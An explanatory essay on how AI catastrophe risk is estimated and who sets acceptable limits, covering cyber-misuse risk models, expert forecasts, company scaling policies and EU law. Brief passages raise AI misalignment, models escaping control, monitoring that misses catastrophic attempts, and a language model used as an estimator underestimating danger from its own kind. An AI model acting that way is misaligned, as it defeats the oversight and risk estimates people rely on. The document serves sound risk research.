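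Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on deaths still takes the 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator could use crashes as an early guide, since 65 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement in the crash rate, but self-driving cars might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and more fatal ones. The human benchmark also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected people better in crashes.

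All three replies depend on society surviving some failures and learning from them. A regulator can tolerate a few extra crashes in a pilot study, but not an engineered pandemic. For harms on that scale, it would need to estimate the risk before the first failure.

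## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be calculated?

Researchers can calculate a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but so far it depends mostly on expert judgement, and estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, and they can't run a test in which people really try to start a pandemic. So, as with nuclear reactors, they have to use a risk model, which maps the steps that lead to a harm.

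The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act, already calls for them to model and estimate risks using "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define the phrase, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

One of the most detailed methods comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

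1. Choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, the possible combinations of attacker, target and method come to about 560, so the researchers keep a few that are realistic and represent many others.
2. Build the chain of events. Each scenario needs a number of attackers, a number of attempts per attacker each year, a probability of success for every step of an attempt, and the damage that a successful attack does.
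3. Set a baseline. The researchers estimate all these values for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Pick indicators, which are things that a tester can measure about an AI model. For now these are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The fifth step connects a test result to a harm. The researchers arrange a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. For each one, they ask every expert to imagine an AI model that reliably completes tasks up to that difficulty and usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete this part of the attack. Because the model is imaginary, the estimates also cover models that nobody has built yet.

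A simplified ransomware scenario, with invented numbers, shows how to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds. To hold a small company's files for ransom, criminals have to get into the network, reach the important files and lock them. Without AI, the chances of completing these steps are 50%, 40% and 60%, each assuming that any earlier steps worked, so an attempt succeeds 12% of the time. With AI, the chances rise to 60%, 50% and 70%, so an attempt succeeds 21% of the time.

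| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 12% | 21% | 1.75 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected damage per year | $48 million | $139 million | 2.9 times |

No single factor doubles, but the total almost triples because the increases multiply. Evaluators who tested only whether AI helps criminals get into networks would find an improvement from 50% to 60% and might call it modest.

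The real calculation uses ranges instead of single numbers. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers fit a curve to these answers. For quantities such as damage, the average of the curve is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $2 million. The average is $475,000, more than twice the best guess, so multiplying everyone's best guesses would give too low a total. Instead, a computer draws a random value for every factor from one expert's probability curves, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The results form a distribution with an average and a range.

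### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the first large trial of the method. It models nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments, and measures all the harm in dollars. Its indicators are the benchmarks Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.

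Expert time was the main constraint. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario alone, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again. This took weeks or months, so human experts estimated the effect of AI in that scenario only. For the others, the study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate estimates in the roles of five different security specialists. A human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

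In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateur fraud, where the language model's written rationale included AI's skill at writing personalised emails. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could complete every task in both benchmarks. The increases came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and in others from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

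In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's rationale was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from the language model often replacing baseline ranges that had long upper tails with narrower, more symmetrical ones. That lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, as the $475,000 example suggests.

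Both the human experts and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, which makes it the best check on the model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. If the model's estimates were also too low for the other scenarios, the study understates their risk, but nobody knows whether the experts or the model came closer to the truth.

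The human experts and the language model both made mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could complete harder tasks, even though that model could by definition complete all the easier ones too. The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has a reason to give a wider range, but only some consistently gave wider ranges in such cases, and others hardly did so at all.

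There is some evidence that expert review catches errors in the baseline. The researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many case histories, so it doesn't show that experts could do the same for biological weapons.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They offer the numbers as a starting point for criticism and think comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most, are more useful than the totals. The results are also dated because AI models have become much better at hacking since the study.

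A second study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examined a larger disaster, an attack by programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, identified one hard step that prevents most criminals from making such a worm, and asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters how the risk would change if AI made that step widely achievable. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was a small pilot, and GovAI stresses that all its estimates are highly uncertain.

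GovAI's question is similar to Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold, which limits how many percentage points an AI model may add to the chance of a given harm. To apply such a threshold, a regulator would need the actual probabilities as well as the ratio between them. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 10% to 30% both triple the chance of harm, but the first adds two percentage points and the second adds twenty.

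### Networks and bands

The SaferAI method starts with an attack and calculates the damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start with a threshold and ask how likely it is that AI will cause the world to cross it. They propose to calculate this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. (SaferAI also uses such networks, but mainly to combine the steps of an attack.)

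The case study is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a doubling of phishing losses within a year. In a very small network with invented numbers, whether losses reach that threshold depends on whether AI can write messages that fool most people (a 60% chance) and whether email filters keep up (a 70% chance).

| AI messages fool most people | Filters keep up | Chance of this combination | Chance that losses then double |
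|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 18% | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 42% | 10% |
| No | No | 12% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 2% |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the results gives a 15% chance of crossing the threshold. If an experiment shows that AI messages fool most people, only the first two rows remain possible, and the chance rises to 22%. If the regulator could also make sure that the filters kept up, the chance would drop to 10%. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If losses doubled, the chance that the filters had failed to keep up would rise from 30% to 68%.

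This ability to take in new evidence is the network's main appeal to regulators, because AI models change every few months. The network can also combine different kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, personalised phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite counts of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment could help estimate the probability that AI messages fool people. The counts are harder to use, because they don't show how many of the extra attacks involved AI.

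Bayesian networks become unwieldy as they grow. A point that depends on two yes-or-no facts needs four probabilities, as in the table, but one that depends on ten needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which is a problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders respond to each other. And if the threshold is vague, the network's result will be too. The paper's sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and the paper acknowledges that this threshold keeps some of the vagueness it criticises in company policies.

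Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Their assessors begin by going through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, looking for hazards in each. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, then place it on a ten-level scale that combines severity with likelihood. For the likelihood they suggest this formula, which Murray and colleagues reproduce:

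chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that harm follows, if someone does

Multiplying probabilities of 25%, 2% and 2% gives 1 in 10,000. But if each value could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. Reporting a band that spans a factor of ten or more, rather than a single figure, gives the reader a fair idea of how rough the estimate is. But legal limits based on bands are awkward, because a small change in one judgement can move an AI system into the next band.

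The systematic search for hazards is probably the most useful part of this approach. SaferAI favours scenarios that have already been common, which makes sense for estimating next year's cybercrime but could miss a new kind of attack. However, a systematic search produces a very long list, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

### What the calculations leave out

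A September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what still stands in the way of reliable AI risk models. Several of the people who wrote it had worked on the methods above, so the field's own researchers recognise most of these problems.

Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Estimating all these relationships would take experts a lot of time, but ignoring them can distort the total. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be useless or very useful to criminals. If it is useless, 100 groups attack and 5% succeed, which makes 5 successful attacks. If it is very useful, 300 groups attack and 25% succeed, which makes 75. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 5 and 75, or 40. But someone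 who multiplied the average number of groups (200) by the average success rate (15%) would get 30. That figure is too low because a useful AI model both attracts more attackers and makes each of them more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this connection.

To estimate how much AI helps attackers, researchers need a baseline of what attackers achieve without it. That baseline is becoming harder to find because fewer attackers now work without AI, and public records of software vulnerabilities typically don't show whether AI was used in an attack. Researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and give only some of them an AI model. Such an experiment can measure how much AI helps a novice at a practice task, but not how much it helps a government's best hackers. A world without AI also provides no baseline for the risk that an AI system escapes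 human control.

Validation is a more fundamental problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, and researchers can make similar comparisons for common cybercrimes. If a risk model predicts that losses will increase tenfold and they hardly change, something in the model is wrong. A model of catastrophic risk could be checked this way only after the kind of event it is meant to help prevent. The workshop's more modest suggestions were to vary each assumption to see whether the conclusion changes, or to test one step of the chain with an experiment. A risk model that passes these checks is at least coherent and partly supported, though its overall estimate could still be far off.

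The field has no agreed structure for a risk model either, so two groups studying the same danger may produce figures that nobody can compare. Participants preferred to run several designs and look at where they agree, as weather forecasters do, rather than have everyone adopt one. Two risk models might give very different figures for yearly damage but agree on which of three defences would reduce it most. That would be enough to choose a defence, but not to decide whether an AI model was within a legal limit.

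Workshop participants also warned that many estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is over a limit but not that it is under one. The SaferAI figures, however, could be too high or too low overall, like those in the 1975 reactor study. They leave out unlisted routes to success, which lowers them, but they also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve, which raises them.

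The SaferAI simulation is also limited for catastrophes because it varies the experts' estimates of average yearly damage but doesn't simulate good and bad years. An attack that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $100 billion does an average of $100 million in damage a year. If the experts agreed on these numbers, every run of the simulation would give $100 million, even though there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion. A reader might wrongly conclude that there was no chance of losing more than $1 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend that researchers model such extreme events separately.

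Using language models as experts saves time but is circular, because the models are estimating the danger of systems like themselves. A more capable model might even have reasons to underestimate the danger. The problems known so far are more ordinary, such as ranges that are too narrow and a tendency to repeat whatever is common in the training data.

### "Low", "meaningful" and other estimates in use

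AI companies mostly describe risk in words. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cybersecurity thresholds in company safety policies and found undefined terms such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few policies contained numbers. Magic, which develops AI for coding, set one threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's threshold referred to vulnerabilities that expert teams would need at least a month to find. An early version of OpenAI's policy, from 2023, would have rated an AI model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that figure for unknown reasons. These numbers all measure how much an AI model helps an attacker, so they are still capability thresholds.

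Anthropic goes beyond listing capabilities and reports on the risk itself. Its report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this conclusion in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

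METR and Anthropic both call the risk "low," but they may disagree about the next model. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it could stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards keep working. But if it is low because the models lack certain abilities, that conclusion will no longer hold once they gain them. One reader might also call a risk of 1 in 1,000 low, while another might reserve the word for 1 in a million.

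Many experts have estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a whole, and their estimates differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates moved little closer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, which is consistent with that estimate if most of the danger comes from later ones.

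Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some researchers for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. These answers are evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they look more like expressions of concern than measurements.

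A regulator could do little with such figures. A limit of 1% by 2100 would fall between the two medians in the tournament, so whether the risk exceeded the limit would depend on which group of forecasters the regulator chose. The figures also cover every AI model that anyone may ever build, and there is no obvious way to work out how much of the risk comes from the one a company wants to release next month.

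### Is a rough number better than a word?

The usual objection to these calculations is false precision. A figure such as $139 million looks like a measurement even if most of the inputs are guesses, and a more detailed risk model can make this worse by adding more guesses. Workshop participants doubted that much extra detail was worthwhile with today's data.

SaferAI replies in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that putting a number on a risk forces people to reveal their assumptions. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its AI model will attempt something catastrophic, and a 1 in 50 chance that its monitoring will miss the attempt. The combined risk is 1 in 5,000. A reviewer who thinks the monitoring would miss one attempt in five can recalculate the risk as 1 in 500, and the two sides then know exactly what they disagree about. If the company had only called the risk "low"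 and the reviewer had called it "moderate", the source of the disagreement would be much harder to find.

A commenter on the post accepted that explicit reasoning helps auditors but doubted that it makes the estimate more accurate. The commenter suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them directly how much damage they expect. Experts could then consider that more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes profitable, or that defenders will spend more after heavy losses. A chain of fixed probabilities leaves out such reactions, which may matter more than any step in the chain. The commenter also argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the structure the organisers chose for the calculation hides that disagreement.

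SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering a broad question may imagine quite different scenarios. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but acknowledged that this might not apply to AI. It would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. The comparison seems well worth making. If the direct answers came out five times higher than the calculated total, the researchers would know that either the chain or the experts had missed something, and could ask the experts what it was.

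A rough estimate can show whether an AI model meets a legal limit if the estimated risk is far enough from that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A model with an estimated risk of 1 in a million would clearly pass, and one with an estimated risk of 1 in 100 would clearly fail. But if the estimate were 1 in 30,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the model met the limit. A limit that settled only the clear cases would still be useful, but regulators would need to know that the error is no more than a factor of ten. For common cybercrimes, researchers can check this by comparing their estimates with each year's losses. For an engineered pandemic, they have no losses to compare, so experts have to guess the size of the error too.

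## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable?

Even if people knew the exact size of a risk, they could still disagree about whether it was acceptable and where to set the limit. Suppose everyone agreed that a new AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that killed 1,000 people. Some people would release the model because they expected it to speed up medical research and save more lives than would be lost in attacks. Others would refuse because the victims would have had no say in the decision.

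Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in setting a limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

### Benefits, costs and doubt

Larger benefits can justify a looser limit on risk, but someone has to measure them. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue as a measure of aviation's benefit to society, divided it by the number of deaths, and applied the same ratio to shipping. For example, using invented numbers, if aviation earned $2 billion in revenue for each death, a class of ships that earned $10 billion a year would be allowed up to five deaths a year. By the same rule, an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be allowed 25. A free model that helped scientists discover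 an antibiotic would be allowed almost none, because it would earn little revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue leaves out many of the benefits people hope for from AI, such as basic scientific advances.

Most regulators seem to have avoided this calculation and copied limits from other industries or countries. Many limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, but limits for disasters vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator copying an existing limit could therefore choose between values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

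Safety measures cost money, take time, and can make a model less useful. A filter against biological weapons might also block 1 in 200 legitimate questions from biologists, and a stricter filter would stop more attackers but obstruct more research. A regulator can allow for these drawbacks by loosening the limit on risk. Or it can fix the limit and consider them only when deciding how far below it the risk should be, as British nuclear regulators do when they require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

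When risk estimates are uncertain, regulators have to decide which way to err. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious regulator would approve only models with an estimated risk below 1 in 100,000, and so would block some that were safe enough. A regulator more worried about losing the benefits of AI might approve anything up to 1 in 1,000, and let through some models that were too dangerous. Both have the same official limit, but the first is 100 times stricter in practice. Koessler and colleagues think the safety margin should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

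### Is one large disaster worse than many small ones?

The simplest limit on deaths caps the expected number, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 1,000,000 deaths both give one expected death. Such a limit therefore treats them alike, though many people would find the second more alarming.

Dutch nuclear rules are stricter about larger accidents. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable probability per year is

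1 / (100,000 × N²)

The table compares this with a rule that starts from the same limit for ten deaths and keeps the expected number of deaths constant.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit with constant expected deaths | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) |

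Both risks above would break the Dutch rule. The 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths is 100,000 times too high, and the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 1,000,000 deaths is a billion times too high.

There are good reasons to be stricter about large disasters. A disaster that killed a million people would overwhelm hospitals and might bring down governments, so the number of deaths understates the harm. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. But strictness about disasters can lead to more deaths elsewhere. If the same money could prevent either ten expected deaths from bad medical advice or one from an engineered pandemic, a rule like the Dutch one might require a company to spend it on the pandemic. It seems reasonable to spend something extra to avoid disasters from which society could not recover, but dividing by N² is a convention, and nobody could verify a probability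 of 1 in a quadrillion.

### Whose risk, and compared with what?

A limit on total expected deaths doesn't account for how the risk is spread among people. If 10 million people each face a 1 in a million chance of death, the expected number of deaths is ten. It is also ten if 100 people each face a 1 in 10 chance, which would be much less fair to those 100. Regulators often deal with this by setting one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people. Some also protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

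How much risk is acceptable also depends on consent. A passenger in a driverless taxi accepts some risk in return for the ride, but someone who dies in a pandemic that began with a chatbot's help may never have used one. The victims could live anywhere, so a limit chosen in California or Brussels would in effect also apply to people who had no vote there.

A regulator must also decide whether to limit the total risk or only the risk a new model adds. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the increase. They would state the increase in absolute terms, as their cybercrime template does with percentage points.

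But a limit on added risk needs a baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack was 1% before AI, each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, and the limit is 0.2 points. If the regulator compares each model with the world just before its release, 20 models can all comply while the total risk rises to 3%. If it compares the total risk with the world before AI, the third model breaks the limit. That would stop the risk from rising further, but the first two companies would have used up the whole allowance, so the regulator would have to divide it among companies, as governments do with pollution permits.

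Competition makes the choice of baseline more important. If a company can include the models it expects its competitors to release in the baseline, its own model may seem to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Companies set most of the limits now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Governments did not give the companies a level of risk to use, and the companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or in other ways.

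The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a procedure for companies to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the relevant part. The chairs who drafted it assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added protections and repeated the assessment.

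This procedure includes a test and a consequence, but each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. One company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given disaster while another accepts at most 1 in a million, and each could try to justify its choice. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate". CSET stresses that they must at least set their criteria in advance, which prevents them from relaxing a limit just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks if they record how and why.

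METR, which evaluates AI models, has written a template to help companies draft such a framework. The template describes an "unacceptable" tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety measures. That is circular, so the tier gets its meaning from the examples of capabilities that follow, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. The code does not require this wording.

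Company frameworks also rely mainly on descriptions of capabilities. The table covers the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for the other three frameworks, the versions that the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed in November 2025.

| Company and date | How it describes the danger | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Abilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons | A doubling in the speed of AI progress; AI that can replace all its researchers at a cost within a factor of five |
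| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Recommended levels of security against theft, from a scale by RAND |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dangerous abilities and behaviour, partly measured by benchmarks | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests; dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |

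None of these numbers limits the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's figures define a level of harm, as those in the American state laws do. Anthropic's figures describe how fast AI is improving. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Even a gain that large wouldn't show how likely anyone was to be hurt.

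xAI's two rates come closest to complete numerical limits, because each combines a measurable quantity with a test and a maximum value that the company uses to decide on release. Their values are the weak part. If a model answered 5% of restricted requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. MASK puts pressure on models to contradict what they believe, and under xAI's limit a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. As xAI chose both values itself, it could also change them.

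Competition affects the limits AI companies set for themselves. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take by itself from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the more demanding ones alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

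The argument has some force, since one company's restraint does little if another releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But it also means that a company's limit may loosen when competition makes the danger greatest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice, though it warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on to make important decisions.

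Anthropic's risk reports also give its view on whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks, a judgement made by a company that profits from the models. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code requires companies to separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, support its management and provide assurance. Such arrangements make it harder for one executive to approve a model alone, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

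### Proposals for public limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on outsiders. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, but neither proposal includes a numerical limit.

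Governments have moved slowly. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

Raman and colleagues published their recommendations on intolerable risks the same month, to help governments and companies fill this gap. They suggest comparing a model with a suitable baseline to decide whether the model increases a risk minimally or substantially. The developer would then map each outcome's likelihood against its severity and leave a margin for error. Raman and colleagues want experts, companies and the public to set thresholds together, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones after a disaster.

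Their definition of intolerable risk covers much more than the catastrophes in most company frameworks. An earlier draft covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After consultations, they added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation. The broader definition is fairer to people who are more likely to lose a job or be refused a loan because of AI than to die in an AI-assisted attack. It also makes the limit harder to write, because it includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people will disagree about which alterations are unwelcome.

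Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued in interviews that the chance of human extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million per year. He compares this with nuclear power, where people expect the yearly chance of a meltdown to be extremely small even though a meltdown would be far less serious than extinction.

With about 8 billion people alive, Russell's ceiling would allow about 80 expected deaths a year. By that measure it is more lenient than the Dutch nuclear rule, but current estimates of the risk are still far above it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 5,000 times the ceiling. The AI specialists' estimate was about eight times as high. A regulator that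 adopted Russell's figure would not need to decide which group to trust, because both estimates far exceed it.

Developers would struggle to show that any advanced model met the limit, because nobody has a method that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in a million. The limit would therefore work mainly by putting the burden of proof on developers, and could stop the most advanced projects until someone found a much better way to demonstrate safety. Supporters may see this as the purpose of the limit, but a government would need to defend the limit openly as a decision to forgo or delay the benefits of those projects.

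Other proposals avoid probabilities by drawing *red lines*, meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI for. For instance, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

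A red line may be easier to negotiate than a risk limit because countries don't have to agree on the value of a life or the benefits of a model. But inspectors would still need numbers to apply it. If a model copied itself in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and only when a tester gave it unusual access, inspectors would have to decide whether it had crossed the line.

### What does "acceptable" mean in law?

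Under the AI Act, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined an earlier draft of the Act, which required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" in light of the state of the art. They thought this unworkable if read narrowly, since a company can nearly always do a little more. They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits. They also argued that judgements about acceptable risk need public legitimacy, which would require regulators to give guidance and the people affected to have a say.

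Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the final law as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), in which the state of the art helps to show what is practicable. For example, an AI system that balances an electricity grid might have a rare fault that could cause a blackout. The company can't call the fault acceptable if similar systems elsewhere have solved the problem, but it has a better argument for doing so if nobody knows how to fix it. As methods improve, the law would require lower risk without being amended.

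This interpretation gives "acceptable" some meaning, but it mainly tests whether a company has tried hard enough. A company could follow the best available practice and still produce a very dangerous system. British nuclear regulators have a numerical ceiling above which no amount of effort makes a risk acceptable. Teichmann compares the AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI to that ceiling, but the Act has no equivalent number for the high-risk systems it permits. Teichmann accepts that a company should not deploy a system if even the best methods leave too much risk, so somebody still has to decide where that limit is.

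It is also unclear how far a company may count a system's benefits in its favour. EU law on medical devices expressly lets manufacturers weigh risks against benefits, but the AI Act, which can apply to the same product, concentrates on risks. Suppose one diagnostic tool finds 95 of 100 cancers but nobody can explain its decisions, and another finds 90 and is easy to explain. A manufacturer might reasonably choose the more accurate tool, but it can't be sure that a regulator would accept the loss of explainability.

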